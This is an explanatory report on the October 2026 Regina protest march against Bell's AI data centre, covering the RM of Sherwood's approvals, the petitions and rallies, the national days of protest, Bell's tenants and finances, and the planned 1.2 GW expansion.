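# The Regina march of October 2026 against Bell's AI data centre

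## The places, the companies and the governments involved

On Saturday, 3 October 2026, protesters gathered in front of city hall in Regina, the capital of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, and marched around downtown. They opposed a very large AI data centre that Bell Canada, a national telephone and internet company, was building just outside the city, and they demanded more transparency about it. Chiong (2026) reported in *Community rallies against the AI data centre* that people in other Canadian and US cities demonstrated the same day, a National Day of Protest against AI data centres. Nineteen days before the march, Bell and the Saskatchewan government had announced a plan to quadruple the project's size.

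### What an AI data centre does, and why its size comes in megawatts

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers, using huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. Running a model means computing an answer each time a user sends a request. Both need thousands of specialised chips. Users can reach the centre from anywhere with a good fibre-optic connection, so it can be built in a prairie field.

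Developers give a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) because its power supply limits how many chips it can run. Floor area is a less reliable measure, since operators can pack chips much more tightly in one hall than in another. A megawatt is a rate of use, so a centre drawing 300 MW uses 300 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour. A thousand megawatts make one gigawatt (GW). Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, which the operator has to remove. Some data centres do that by evaporating fresh water. Bell has chosen closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid.

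The first phase of Bell's project is a 300 MW data centre, which Bell (2026) announced together with the province on 16 March. When the protesters marched, crews were building only this phase, a quarter of the total announced capacity. The expansion, which Bell and the province announced on 14 September, would add up to 900 MW, for a total of 1.2 GW and an estimated investment of more than $50 billion. It is based on a non-binding memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent, according to Telecompaper's *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan*. The day after the announcement, Friesen (2026) pointed out in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* that the expansion still needed customers, power and approvals.

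The largest data centres are usually called "hyperscale", though definitions vary. The Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, sets the threshold at 50 MW in a toolkit for communities, and equates that with the electricity for about 37,500 homes. The first phase in Regina is six times that threshold and the full campus 24 times, so the exact cutoff makes little difference to whether the label applies. Vancity Lookout, a Vancouver news outlet that cited the toolkit, counted five hyperscale data centres operating in Canada and at least 96 more in development.

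*Opportunity Knocks*, by the public policy scholars Longo and Hurlbert, equates 300 MW with the demand of roughly 300,000 Saskatchewan households. The toolkit's ratio would give 225,000, because it assumes that an average home uses more electricity. Both figures are only rough guides. For the full 1.2 GW, the toolkit's ratio gives 900,000 homes and Longo and Hurlbert's gives 1.2 million, in a province of about 1.2 million people.

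### Outside the city, inside the RM

The site is in the Rural Municipality (RM) of Sherwood, next to Regina. The RM has its own zoning powers and a council of seven, headed by a reeve (the rural counterpart of a mayor). Living in Regina does not give a person a vote for this council, which approved the data centre. The first phase takes up about 160 acres (65 hectares). The Regina radio station 620 CKRM placed it near Park Street and Old Highway 16, east of where Wascana Parkway merges with Ring Road. Bell wanted almost 900 more acres for the expansion.

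That council made decisions on rezoning and development agreements. Rezoning changes the permitted use of a piece of land. The land for the first phase was rezoned from agricultural to light industrial, according to council documents cited in The Energy Mag's *Bell Canada Advances AI Fabric Expansion With Proposed 160-Acre Campus* (2026). A development agreement is a contract between the municipality and the developer that sets the conditions for building on the site.

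| Body | What it decides | Its part in the project up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RM of Sherwood | Zoning and the development agreement | Rezoned land for the first phase and for the expansion; approved the first phase's development agreement |
| City of Regina | The city's own services and land | Had no zoning vote, because the site lies outside the city |
| Province of Saskatchewan | Environmental review, farm land rules, and the Crown utilities SaskPower, SaskTel and SaskEnergy | Backed the project, agreed to power the first phase and signed the memorandum on the expansion |
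| Government of Canada | Federal impact assessment | Replied in June that it could no longer order one |

The marchers met outside city hall, but the city council had no power to refuse the project. The deciding votes took place at the RM. City hall was still a sensible place to ask for information and for a position on the city's own services.

Some critics think the RM was the wrong body to decide on the project. Money.ca reported the complaint that Saskatchewan leaves councils used to farm zoning and light industrial parks to judge multi-billion-dollar projects with little provincial guidance. Rural politicians tend to defend the arrangement. "It should be left to the RMs," Bill Huber, president of the Saskatchewan Association of Rural Municipalities, told reporters in August, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026). Huber was responding to the province's announcement of a process for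 data centres, and he thought making it public would ease ratepayers' nerves. The process may well help with the next project, but it came four months after the RM had approved Bell's first phase.

The province reviews a project through an environmental impact assessment, a formal study of the project's effects that is open to public review before the environment minister decides on the project. Saskatchewan's environment ministry said that it had not completed an assessment for the data centre and that not every project requires one, CTV News reported. Bell says on its information page for Regina that the project does need a provincial assessment before it starts operating.

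The federal government has a separate review process under the Impact Assessment Act, but the opportunity to use it ended early. The law bars the minister from designating a project for review once the work has "substantially begun". The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Vice-President's response* dates the start of ground clearing and pile testing to 21 April, the day after the RM approved the development agreement. The first request for a federal review went in on 8 May, less than three weeks later.

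Whichever of these processes applies, governments in Canada also have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that may affect their rights. The member of George Gordon First Nation who made the May request argued in a *Formal Request for Designation* (2026) that the Crown had ignored this duty. The agency's reply was based instead on the state of the construction work.

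### Bell and its parent company

Bell Canada belongs to BCE Inc., and Mirko Bibic is president and chief executive of both. Bell AI Fabric, the Bell business that builds data centres and sells AI computing capacity, is responsible for the data centre. Bell plans to put the business's head office in the Regina area. Much of the computing will serve other firms. Longo and Hurlbert name two US companies, Cerebras and CoreWeave, as tenants with long-term contracts.

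The first application to the RM was a letter of intent from a numbered company, 102226744 Saskatchewan Ltd., and did not name Bell. 620 CKRM traced the company to Bell through letters that Saskatchewan Polytechnic and the University of Regina had sent to the council.

BCE also owns CTV News and the business channel BNN Bloomberg, which both cover the project, through its wholly owned subsidiary Bell Media. BNN Bloomberg printed a note on CTV's ownership with its August story. It also ran CTV's report on the expansion, *Bell AI data centre project near Regina to quadruple in size* (Prisciak, 2026), so the two versions count as one source. BCE's ownership is a reason to check both outlets' coverage against that of outsiders such as the public broadcaster CBC. It is a weak reason to discard the coverage, since CTV has also carried criticism from politicians who accuse the province of telling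 people to "trust them" about the project.

### The province, the opposition and Ottawa

Premier Scott Moe leads the Saskatchewan Party government, which has promoted the data centre since the day it was announced. The government also supplies Bell through the province's main utilities, which are Crown corporations, or companies owned by the province. Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026) describes roles for three of them in the first phase. SaskPower connects the site to the grid and sells it electricity. SaskTel links it to Bell's national fibre network. SaskEnergy was to build a gas pipeline and a meter station for generators on the site. Jeremy Harrison, the minister for the Crown Investments Corporation, has been one of the project's most visible defenders.

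The expansion falls under a different electricity rule, Saskatchewan's Bring Your Own Power policy, which makes large new data centres supply their own electricity instead of drawing on the provincial grid. Bell says that it and a partner will pay for gas-fired generation elsewhere in the province.

This leaves the provincial government in an awkward position. It champions the investment, owns the companies that will earn money from it, and has an environment minister who rules on assessments. In April it also filled four seats on the RM council, after the reeve and three councillors resigned and left too few members to hold a valid meeting. None of this shows that any decision was improper, but it helps explain why so much of the protest was about disclosure, because people would normally ask the government to check the developer's figures, and the government had a stake in the project.

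The official opposition is the New Democratic Party (NDP), led by Carla Beck. On 15 September, a day after the expansion became public, Beck launched an online petition to pause construction, citing a lack of consultation with residents (Chiong, 2026, *AI data centre expansion faces growing opposition*). The party continued to seek a pause rather than a cancellation. When Harrison visited the site on 1 October to show off its progress, the NDP again called on the province to consult before building (Simes, 2026, *Construction of Bell Canada’s AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up*).

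The federal government has appeared mostly as a supporter. Prime Minister Mark Carney was with Moe for the announcement of the expansion at an investment summit in Toronto (Karadeglija, 2026, *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit*, The Canadian Press).

### Timeline, February to December 2026

The dates of the RM council's votes and appointments up to April are those that Bell gives on its information page.

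- 9 February: The RM council gave the first phase's rezoning its final readings, three weeks after the first reading.
- 16 March: Bell and the province announced the first phase.
- March: The reeve and three councillors of the RM resigned.
- 23 March: A 14-year-old's petition against the data centre had close to 11,000 signatures, according to Kitchen (2026), in *Opposition to proposed AI data centre growing in Regina*.
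- 10 April: The province appointed an interim reeve and three interim councillors.
- 18 April: Nearly 200 people protested at the provincial legislature, by the count in CBC News' *Regina residents rally against proposed AI data centre* (2026).
- 20 April: The RM council unanimously approved the development agreement, with protesters banging on the windows, as Global News described the meeting.
- 21 April: Ground clearing and pile testing began.
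- 8 and 15 May: Two requests for a federal impact assessment reached Ottawa, as Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Bell AI Fabric Data Centre Project* (2026) records.
- 5 June: The agency replied that the minister could not designate the project.
- 27 June: Opponents of AI data centres held a national day of action in cities across Canada.
- 26 August: The province announced its process for data centres.
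- 14 September: Bell and the province announced the expansion.
- 15 September: Beck launched the NDP's petition for a pause.
- 1 October: Harrison toured the construction site.
- 3 October: Protesters rallied at Regina city hall and marched through the downtown.
- 9 October: MobileSyrup's *Bell wants to buy nearly 900 acres* (2026) reported on the land Bell sought for the expansion, from RM documents.
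- 5 November: The RM council approved the expansion's zoning, a step that clears the land use but not construction or operations, as Blake (2026), in *Bell’s Massive AI Data Centre Expansion Clears Key Vote Near Regina*, noted.
- 5 November: The NDP objected that government appointees held a majority on the council, days before an election, according to Cairns (2026), in *NDP questions timing of rezoning vote for Bell AI data centre*.
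- 5 November: BCE's chief executive said the company was working to ease tensions over the project, as Hudes (2026), in *Bell’s data centre in Saskatchewan faces opposition*, reported.
- 9 November: About 100 people voted in the RM's two contested divisions, by the estimate of Robert (2026), in *Saskatchewan’s Not Losing Democracy. We’re Just Now Used to Living Without It*; the new reeve, Carl Husum, had no opponent.
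- End of December: SaskPower's target, as of March, for completing the first stage of the site's grid connection.

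## The march of 3 October 2026 and the protests before it

The only report of the march that is easy to find is Chiong's, which the Carillon, the University of Regina's student newspaper, published on 26 October, more than three weeks after the event. Chiong described a rally at city hall and a march through the downtown, and wrote that the protesters were "continuing to demand transparency". By then, people in Regina had been petitioning, writing letters and rallying for almost eight months.

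It is unclear who organised the march, how many people came, who spoke, which streets they took and what their signs said. It is also unclear whether any police or politicians were there, or whether the city, the province or Bell replied that day. A local group called No Data Centres on Treaty Land had organised earlier protests and seems the most likely organiser, but this is a guess. Turnout at the earlier rallies is not a good guide to turnout at the march, because by October Bell was planning a campus four times as large and the NDP was collecting signatures for a pause.

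City hall had no vote on the zoning, but it had a small role in the project. In April, 620 CKRM reported that, according to a document that surfaced in February, the city had known about the data centre and had waived its requirement for a concept plan and secondary planning, the more detailed planning that would otherwise have come first. City councillor Shanon Zachidniak had exchanged brief emails with city staff and said they had no concerns about the project. Zachidniak still wanted more information and thought the city should have procedures for assessing something this large. People who felt that no government had properly reviewed the data centre therefore had a specific complaint to take to city hall.

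### Petitions and letters

The plan became public only around the middle of February, after the RM council had finished rezoning the first site on 9 February, according to CTV News. On 13 February a Regina resident started a Change.org petition, *Stop the construction of an AI data center near Regina*. Another petition, *Stop the Bell Fabric AI data centre from being built*, followed on 16 February. Bell officially announced the data centre a month later.

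Only the later petition grew quickly. It is almost certainly the one Kitchen described on 23 March, which a 14-year-old had created and which had close to 11,000 signatures by then, or about 300 a day for five weeks. By mid-September it had 14,339, so fewer than 20 people a day signed in the six months after Kitchen's description. Change.org counted only 60 new signatures in the week the expansion was announced, though some people may have signed the NDP's new petition instead.

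Change.org tries to verify that signatures come from real people, but signers don't have to live in or near Regina. The total is therefore better evidence of how far the news travelled than of how many residents opposed the project. The 13 February petition was much smaller, with 2,408 signatures by mid-June.

The big petition said that large data centres use about 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 50,000 people, and that this would leave less for Saskatchewan's farms. It also said that electricity bills would go up, as they had in Abilene, Texas, where it put the rise at $245 to $307 a month in Canadian dollars after an AI data centre arrived. The petition objected to the use of AI in health care, where clinics were already using AI instead of medical transcriptionists to write notes, and called for the land to be kept for agriculture.

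Some of these figures don't apply well to Regina. The water figure fits very large centres that cool by evaporation, but Bell had said by April that its closed-loop system would need no municipal water for operations. The author also described Abilene as about 60% larger than Regina, when it is a little over half Regina's size. Bell had not yet announced the project when the petition went up, which helps explain why the numbers came from American examples.

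The 13 February petition was more about daily life near the site. Its author worried about power bills, noise, light at night, disturbed wildlife and the discharge of untreated water, and asked the authorities to look at alternatives before allowing construction.

Neither petition listed the RM of Sherwood as a decision-maker. The larger one listed only the provincial environment ministry, and the smaller one listed the ministry, SaskPower and the Regina Planning Commission. These were reasonable choices for people worried about water and power, but the RM council still had to vote on the development agreement, and that vote was the next real chance to stop or delay the project.

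On a Saturday between Bell's announcement in March and the rally of 18 April, residents joined a letter-writing campaign, which CTV News described as one of several in-person events against the project. Jay-Jay Bigsky, who organised the distribution of the letters, said the group had also been phoning people and sending emails to get the word out. "We're speaking, we're gathering. But it feels like we're not being heard," Bigsky told the broadcaster. The group also had its own petition from mid-February with just under 1,900 signatures, which was probably the 13 February petition, since the date and the count both fit.

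### From the legislature to the council chamber

Bigsky also organised the rally of 18 April outside the Saskatchewan legislature, two days before the RM council was due to vote on the development agreement. CBC News counted nearly 200 people, and 620 CKRM reported "hundreds".

The two outlets differed more on the rally's purpose. CBC News described a protest against the lack of consultation, while 620 CKRM summed up the message as a demand to stop the data centre. Each was probably right about part of the crowd. Zachidniak wanted only to delay the decision until voters had elected councillors later in the year, because the province had just appointed four of the RM council's members. Bigsky called the use of appointees an injustice to the people they were supposed to represent.

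The draft agreement had 16 conditions, on matters such as drainage and noise, but they did little to reassure Bigsky, who said, "It's one question answered, two more questions [that] arise." The council approved the agreement two days later.

The protests continued after the vote, even though crews started work on the site the next day. Miller (2026) reported on 26 June, in *National day of protest for AI data centres on Saturday*, that opponents planned a panel discussion, a protest and a potluck for 27 June in Victoria Park, in downtown Regina. Taya Triffo, one of the organisers, said it was the fourth local protest organised through No Data Centres on Treaty Land. A group called Say No to Regina AI Data Centre also gave Miller a statement about "the lack of transparency associated with these builds in Canada". It is unclear how the two groups are related, and they may well share members.

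On the afternoon of Wednesday 23 September, nine days after Bell announced the expansion, protesters went back to the RM of Sherwood. Olecko (2026), in *Protesters disrupt RM of Sherwood meeting over Bell AI data centre expansion*, described them marching around the council building with noise-making devices to try to disrupt the meeting inside. Someone eventually let them in to express their concerns. They chanted "people over profit", among other things, and the council members packed up and left. It is unclear whether the council had finished its business.

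This protest was more confrontational than the April rally. The opponents got a few minutes in the same room as the council, which they had not had on 20 April, but they did not get a discussion. Ten days later they protested at city hall, so since April they had protested at the seats of all three governments below the federal one.

### What the protesters objected to

Many of the objections were about local effects on water, electricity bills, noise and farmland. Bell's main answer on water was the closed-loop system, which Bigsky called a "band-aid being put on our anger". Bigsky told 620 CKRM that such a system would use much more power. Cooling without evaporation generally does take more electricity, but how much more depends on the design and the climate, and Regina's long winters reduce the difference.

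The Saskatchewan Green Party also raised climate concerns in *Opposing an AI Data Centre in Saskatchewan*. It pointed to a coalition of more than 230 environmental groups in the United States that had demanded a moratorium on new data centres, citing emissions, water use and rising electricity bills.

Other people objected to AI itself, or to this use of it. Bigsky listed "the usage of generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) among the reasons for the April rally. During the letter campaign, Bigsky had told CTV News that a data centre would do harm wherever in the province Bell put it. Bigsky called AI "the new tech craze" and compared it with bitcoin and NFTs, digital tokens traded as proof of owning things such as pictures. Bigsky considered all three money-making schemes that served a ruling minority at the expense of working people.

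The comparison with NFTs is the weakest part of this argument, since Bell has tenants with long-term contracts for much of the computing. But the question of who gains and who carries the risk remains, because a data centre with paying customers could still be a poor deal for the people living next to it.

Sally Mahood, a retired family physician at the September protest, had no objection to AI in medicine but thought massive data centres like this one unnecessary. "This is not a humanitarian use of AI. This is about profit seeking," Mahood told Olecko. The big petition's author, by contrast, saw AI in clinics as one of the problems. The view that such data centres are unnecessary had already appeared in the title of CTV News' story about the April rally, *‘It’s not something that we need’*.

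Protesters also objected to how governments had approved the project. Taran Ulrich, another of the September protesters, found it frustrating "that this was not a democratic process" and said that this was what resonated most with people. That is one protester's impression, but it fits the rest of the evidence. People who disagreed about AI could agree that they had heard about the project too late and that appointees should not have voted on it. This probably also explains why transparency was such a prominent demand in October, since people who want no AI data centres anywhere and people who only want to know how loud the fans will be can both support it.

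Opponents also raised treaty rights, as the name No Data Centres on Treaty Land shows. *In cities across Canada, hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre* (Gupta, 2026), a National Observer story republished by Vancity Lookout, quotes a Regina opponent identified only as Lynn, who listed treaty obligations alongside government accountability, water, power costs and noise. Lynn said the issue had united urban and rural people, Indigenous and non-Indigenous. "We deserve to have basic answers about a project of this size," Lynn said, noting that the site was steps away from residential neighbourhoods.

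The protesters were at least partly independent of the opposition NDP. Wendy Wiest, who was also at the RM on 23 September, was disappointed that the NDP had not turned up, and told Olecko that a party in opposition could still act like a leader. The NDP had launched its petition for a pause eight days earlier, and Brittney Senger, its critic for technology and AI, held a press conference about data centres on the day of the protest. Some of the protesters wanted more than a pause.

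### The national days of protest

Regina's protests in June and October were each part of a wider day of protest. The two days had nearly identical names and are easy to confuse.

The first was a Canadian day of action on 27 June. The Council of Canadians, the advocacy group behind the toolkit for communities, promoted it at an online event two days before. In its *From The Ground Up* (2026), the Council invited communities to start their own "decentralized actions" on what it called the National Day of Action against AI Data Centres. It is unclear whether the Council first proposed the date or was publicising other people's plan. It knew many of the people involved because it had hosted a summit on the AI industry in May, with about 270 researchers, trade unionists, environmentalists, Indigenous leaders and local activists. The Council's *Across Canada, people are protesting planned AI data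 centres* lists Regina with Hamilton, Vancouver and Saint John as places where opponents had held street protests.

Guerric Haché, an organiser with the group NO AI Vancouver, told Gupta that people had coordinated protests that day in 13 cities besides Vancouver, across British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Ontario and New Brunswick. Besides the gathering in Regina, Miller listed a Saskatchewan protest planned outside city hall in Moose Jaw, a smaller city to the west.

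The Vancouver marchers opposed two data centres linked to TELUS, one of Bell's main competitors. Together they would draw up to 126 MW, less than half of the 300 MW planned for Bell's data centre before the expansion. But the complaints were similar to Regina's, and in both places residents could miss what was planned without anyone breaking a rule. Vancouver's public notices had described one of the projects as "Bulk Data Storage", and residents said they had not understood that it was an AI data centre until TELUS and federal officials announced it in May. The city replied that this was the established zoning category and that it had followed its standard process. In Sherwood, the first application came from a numbered company and did not mention Bell.

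Anne Pasek, a professor at Trent University who studies data centres and climate politics, called this a "country-wide democratic gap". Pasek argued that developers move quickly, while communities lack the information, processes and time to weigh up a project. This fits Regina, where the rezoning was over before the first petition started.

Not everyone who took part that day was against AI. Kayla Piccinin, from the small Alberta town of Olds, was fighting a proposal for ten data centres and ten power plants on one parcel of land about 130 metres from Piccinin's front door. Piccinin told Gupta, "I'm not necessarily anti-AI," but objected to having the buildings and a 1.4 GW gas plant so close to homes and schools. Residents of Olds and nearby towns joined the protests in Calgary, Red Deer and Edmonton.

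The United States held its own day of protests three weeks later, on 18 July. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) described it as the first nationwide effort of this kind there. A co-founder of HumansFirst, the group that coordinated the protests, once led part of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that began in 2009. The group complained of an "unacceptable infringement on our liberty". Bigsky's language about a ruling minority comes from the political left, but both were angry that companies were building on this scale without answering to the people nearby.

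It is unclear who called the October day of protest or how many Canadian and US cities took part. Chiong called it the National Day of Protest against AI data centres, but the organisers in Vancouver used a different name. Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)* reposted NO AI Vancouver's notice, which called 3 October the "International Day of Protest Against AI". The notice listed sign-making in a park from 10 in the morning, speeches by municipal election candidates at noon, and a march to the Vancouver Art Gallery at one o'clock. Protesting against AI is a broader aim than protesting against data centres, and the difference in names suggests that local groups agreed on the date more than on their aims.

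On Sunday 4 October, activists in Washington State held events to demand a statewide moratorium on new data centres. KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026) listed four in Seattle alone, and Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026) confirmed afterwards that communities across the state had taken part. This seems to have been a separate campaign, so its events don't belong in the count for 3 October.

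A rally in Edmonton, the capital of Alberta, was probably part of the 3 October protests. Appel (2026), in *Anti-datacentre rally in Edmonton emphasizes Indigenous rights*, reported that more than 100 people gathered outside the provincial legislature. The story's text gives the date as 4 October and its photo caption as 3 October. The caption is more likely to be right because people marched in Regina and Vancouver on 3 October, but Appel did not mention a national day, so whether the rally was part of one is uncertain.

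Much of the Edmonton rally was about Wonder Valley, a 7.5 GW data centre proposed near Grande Prairie in northern Alberta. It would be more than six times the size of Bell's full campus. Alberta's environment ministry had exempted it from an environmental assessment. The province had also given the local municipality a licence for 24 million cubic metres of water for the project. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which relies on the same river, was challenging the licence because nobody had consulted the Nation.

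The nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, asked who had assessed the combined effect of several such projects in one region over decades. Sunshine accepted the province's economic strategy of finding a new market for its natural gas as a fact, but wanted the consequences understood before anyone built. Sunshine said that asking these questions was responsible and did not make the nation anti-development.

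Heather McPherson, a federal NDP member of Parliament from Edmonton, gave a more partisan speech. McPherson criticised governments for fast-tracking data centres while failing to build homes and clean water facilities, and also spoke about AI's effect on jobs and its use in war. McPherson said the opponents were not against technology or construction jobs but were "against getting ripped off."

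## What Bell is building, with whom and at what cost

Simes reported that a frame of steel beams was already standing when Harrison, the Crown Investments minister, toured the site two days before the march. Crews had begun clearing the land a little over five months earlier. By the time of the tour, Bell had released many figures about the data centre, mostly in press releases and on calls with investors. Several are easy to misread, mainly because other companies will put in most of the money.

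### The first phase

The first phase has four data halls, the spaces that hold the computers. Together they will draw 300 MW, or 75 MW each if they are equal in size. Bell expects to open the first hall in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Mirko Bibic, told BNN Bloomberg that all four would be online by the end of 2027 (*Bell plans $1.7B AI data centre in Saskatchewan*, 2026).

Other descriptions of the first phase mention six buildings, or 90,000 square feet. The halls seem to be separate buildings. *Inside Bell's all-Canadian plan to power the country's AI future* (Hemmadi, 2026), a report for the business news site The Logic, described workers in July handling steel reinforcement for the first building and laying electrical pipes for the fourth. The six buildings could therefore be four halls and two supporting buildings, perhaps for offices or electrical equipment, but this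 is a guess.

In March, the Government of Saskatchewan gave the size of the whole development as 90,000 square feet, which is hard to reconcile with 300 MW of power. That would be 3.3 kilowatts per square foot, about as much as two electric kettles running non-stop. The densest AI hardware can use that much in the rows where it stands, but a data centre also needs aisles and rooms for cooling and electrical equipment. The figure may describe only one hall. Four halls of that size would total 360,000 square feet, about 5% of the 160-acre site.

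Construction has moved quickly. By early June, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, crews had finished or started major earthworks, grading, an earth berm and a sound barrier. The first hall could still open late, because getting the equipment that goes inside may be harder than the site work. Hemmadi reported high demand for chillers, generators and transformers across North America, and Michel Richer, president of Bell AI Fabric, acknowledged that "the supply chains are tight".

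Bell hired mostly local firms for the early work. Bell Canada's *Bell Engages Saskatchewan Contractors for Early Phases of 300MW AI Data Centre* (2026) lists eight companies, seven with addresses in Regina or Saskatoon. Hipperson Construction of Regina managed the early works, Maxie's Excavating of Saskatoon did the earthmoving, and WaterMark Consulting monitored well water. Two of the companies with Regina addresses, the piling contractor Soletanche Bachy Canada and the concrete supplier Amrize, are branches of international companies, so some of the profit will leave the province, though their crews may well live nearby.

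The eighth company, Behlen Industries, makes parts in Brandon, Manitoba, for the buildings. John Watson, who heads Bell's business and AI division, gave a somewhat different account in September. He said that the steel came from Saskatchewan and was "now" processed and fabricated there too (Cairns, 2026, *Bell touts Saskatchewan AI expansion as jobs, investment grow*). Both accounts could be true if Bell moved some of the work after May, or if Behlen supplies only part of the steel.

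On 14 May, Bell chose Bird Construction, a national company, as its lead builder. Bird started in Moose Jaw in 1920 and now has its head office in Mississauga, Ontario. Bell Canada's *Bell names construction partners for 300 MW Saskatchewan AI Fabric facility* (2026) also names Alton Tangedal Architect, a Regina firm, as the architect of record, and George Gordon Developments, the business arm of George Gordon First Nation, as a provider of site services.

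Bird also became Bell's preferred builder for future AI data centres. As part of the partnership, Bird agreed to issue Bell warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. If the stock exchange approved, Bell could buy up to 2,625,000 Bird shares at $52 each. It could buy 750,000 of them after Bird delivered the Regina data centre, and the rest as Bird delivered others. Bell can therefore gain if Bird's share price rises above $52, even if the rise is partly due to the work Bell gives it.

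### Bell as a landlord

Bell plans to spend about $1.7 billion on the first phase and has leased all of its capacity to two American companies. Cerebras is taking 160 MW and CoreWeave 140 MW, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre* on the day of the announcement. Cerebras, from Sunnyvale, California, makes unusually large chips that are particularly good at running AI models. CoreWeave, from Livingston, New Jersey, buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power.

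Both tenants sell computing to other companies, so the data centre's end users may be several contracts removed from Bell. CoreWeave's clients include Microsoft and OpenAI, and Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of capacity for running models. It is unclear whether any of that capacity will come from Regina.

Bell builds the data centres, secures their electricity, installs the cooling and connects them to its fibre network. The tenants supply the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre and go out of date fastest. Curtis Millen, Bell's chief financial officer, told Hemmadi that this put Bell on "the more capital-light side of the world" and improved its returns.

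Bell left the data centre business in 2020, when it sold 25 older data centres to Equinix, a large US operator, for $1.04 billion. It returned in May 2025, when it launched Bell AI Fabric with plans for six data centres in British Columbia. By then its main business had almost stopped growing, and by July 2026 its share price had fallen by half in five years. In March, Bell expected to sell 373 MW of AI capacity through 2028, including 300 MW at the Regina data centre.

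Bell presented its forecasts to investors on 16 March. Quartr's *BCE (BCE) Status update summary* (2026), a summary of that call, gives these figures for the first phase once it is fully running:

- revenue of $500 million a year
- earnings of $400 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation
- free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of more than $250 million a year
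- an internal rate of return of about 20%, meaning that the project should earn the equivalent of 20% a year on the money invested in it.

The same day, Bell's parent company raised its 2028 target for AI services revenue from $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The increase equals the data centre's expected revenue, so the higher target depends almost entirely on Regina. In CFJC Today's *Bell CEO ‘confident’ in lofty revenue targets* (2026), Bibic said in May, "I see potential beyond it". The parent company's total revenue was $24.5 billion in 2025, so the data centre would add about 2%, which is a lot for a company with almost no growth.

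Bell is paying with debt and cash on hand, and it expected to spend about $1.3 billion of the total in 2026, according to Cartt.ca's *Bell AI Fabric to build new 300 MW data centre in Saskatchewan*. Tenants are contributing $400 million in setup fees and advance payments. That leaves $1.3 billion of the total for Bell to recover, which would take just over five years with free cash flow of $250 million a year. Vince Valentini, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, similarly told Hemmadi that Bell's spending on AI infrastructure could pay back in as few as five years, while fibre networks can take up to 20.

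A securities filing by Cerebras gives some outside support for the revenue forecast. Cerebras disclosed that in March it signed a ten-year, US$2.2 billion data centre lease in Canada. Bell would not comment on specific contracts, but the month and country fit the Regina project. The lease is worth roughly $300 million a year in Canadian dollars. Cerebras has 160 of the 300 MW, so its share of Bell's forecast revenue would be about $267 million. The two amounts are close, so this is probably the Regina lease and the forecast is probably realistic.

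The leases also protect Bell from some of the risks of the AI business. They are non-cancellable, according to Quartr, and they pass the cost of electricity on to the tenants. Bell collects the same rent whether the price of computing rises or falls.

But the tenants have to stay solvent. Bibic wanted "well-capitalized" tenants, and Hemmadi noted that companies of this type can be volatile. CoreWeave's share price has swung with fears of an AI bubble. Groq, the main tenant of Bell's first AI data centre, in effect sold itself to Nvidia in December 2025. If a tenant failed, Bell would still own the buildings and the power connection, which another company might want, but it could lose months of rent while it looked for a new tenant.

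### How "sovereign" the data centre is

Bell and both governments describe the data centre as sovereign AI infrastructure. Bell has promised to dedicate "a significant portion" of the power to sovereign computing, so that Canadian agencies, researchers and companies can use AI while their data stays in Canada. At the announcement of the expansion, Premier Scott Moe said a Canadian company would store the data and Canadian rules would protect it.

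Bell has already allocated all 300 MW to its tenants, Cerebras and CoreWeave, but Bibic told BNN Bloomberg that Bell had also reserved a significant amount of computing for its own clients. In practice, Bell would resell some of the computing from its tenants' machines. A spokesperson told Hemmadi that Bell could do this with Cerebras's machines for government and business clients.

So a Canadian client could buy computing from Bell, in a Canadian building, and still have an American company's hardware process its data. Ben Beveridge, a Saskatchewan-based consultant, criticised this arrangement in the magazine Policy Options. Both tenants are subject to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American law enforcement compel US technology companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Bell has promised what Beveridge calls residency, which means keeping data on Canadian soil. He distinguished this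 from sovereignty, which means that the operator answers only to Canadian law.

Beveridge's standard is strict. Even Bell might not fully meet it, because its parent company's listing on the New York Stock Exchange and ownership of Ziply, an American fibre company, give US courts some power over it. Clients can reduce the risk by encrypting data and keeping the keys themselves, although a computer usually has to decrypt data to process it. Location also matters, because Canadian courts and regulators have much more power over a building near Regina than over one in Virginia.

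A more basic problem is that Beveridge found no public document that set out how much capacity Bell had reserved for Canadian users, how anyone would track where their data went, or what "sovereign" legally required of Bell or its tenants. "A significant portion" could mean 10% or 50%, so nobody outside the deal can check whether Bell keeps the promise.

The label also has commercial value. Valentini told Hemmadi that provinces and their utilities might favour Canadian companies over foreign ones when allocating scarce electricity, and gave Bell's success with SaskPower as an example. If the label helped Bell get 300 MW from the provincial grid, the public can fairly expect to know what it means.

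The province has since made Canadian ownership one of the principles of its framework for data centres. Bell meets that requirement because it owns the buildings. But the tenants' hardware makes up more than $10 billion of the roughly $12 billion investment in the first phase, so American companies will own about 85% of what is on the site by value.

### The expansion

Bell would add up to nine more buildings from 2027 to 2030 or later. If all nine were data halls, they would average 100 MW each, a third more than the halls in the first phase. Bell had been preparing to expand since at least March, by which time it had reserved neighbouring parcels of land, according to Wealth Professional's *Bell to invest $1.7 billion in Saskatchewan AI data centre build*, which cited CBC News.

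On 16 September, two days after the announcement, the radio host Evan Bray asked Harrison whether the expansion was final and whether the province had signed a memorandum. Harrison answered, "This project is going forward" (650 CKOM, *Power, jobs and costs*, 2026). The first phase was certainly going forward, but his answer was a prediction for the other 900 MW.

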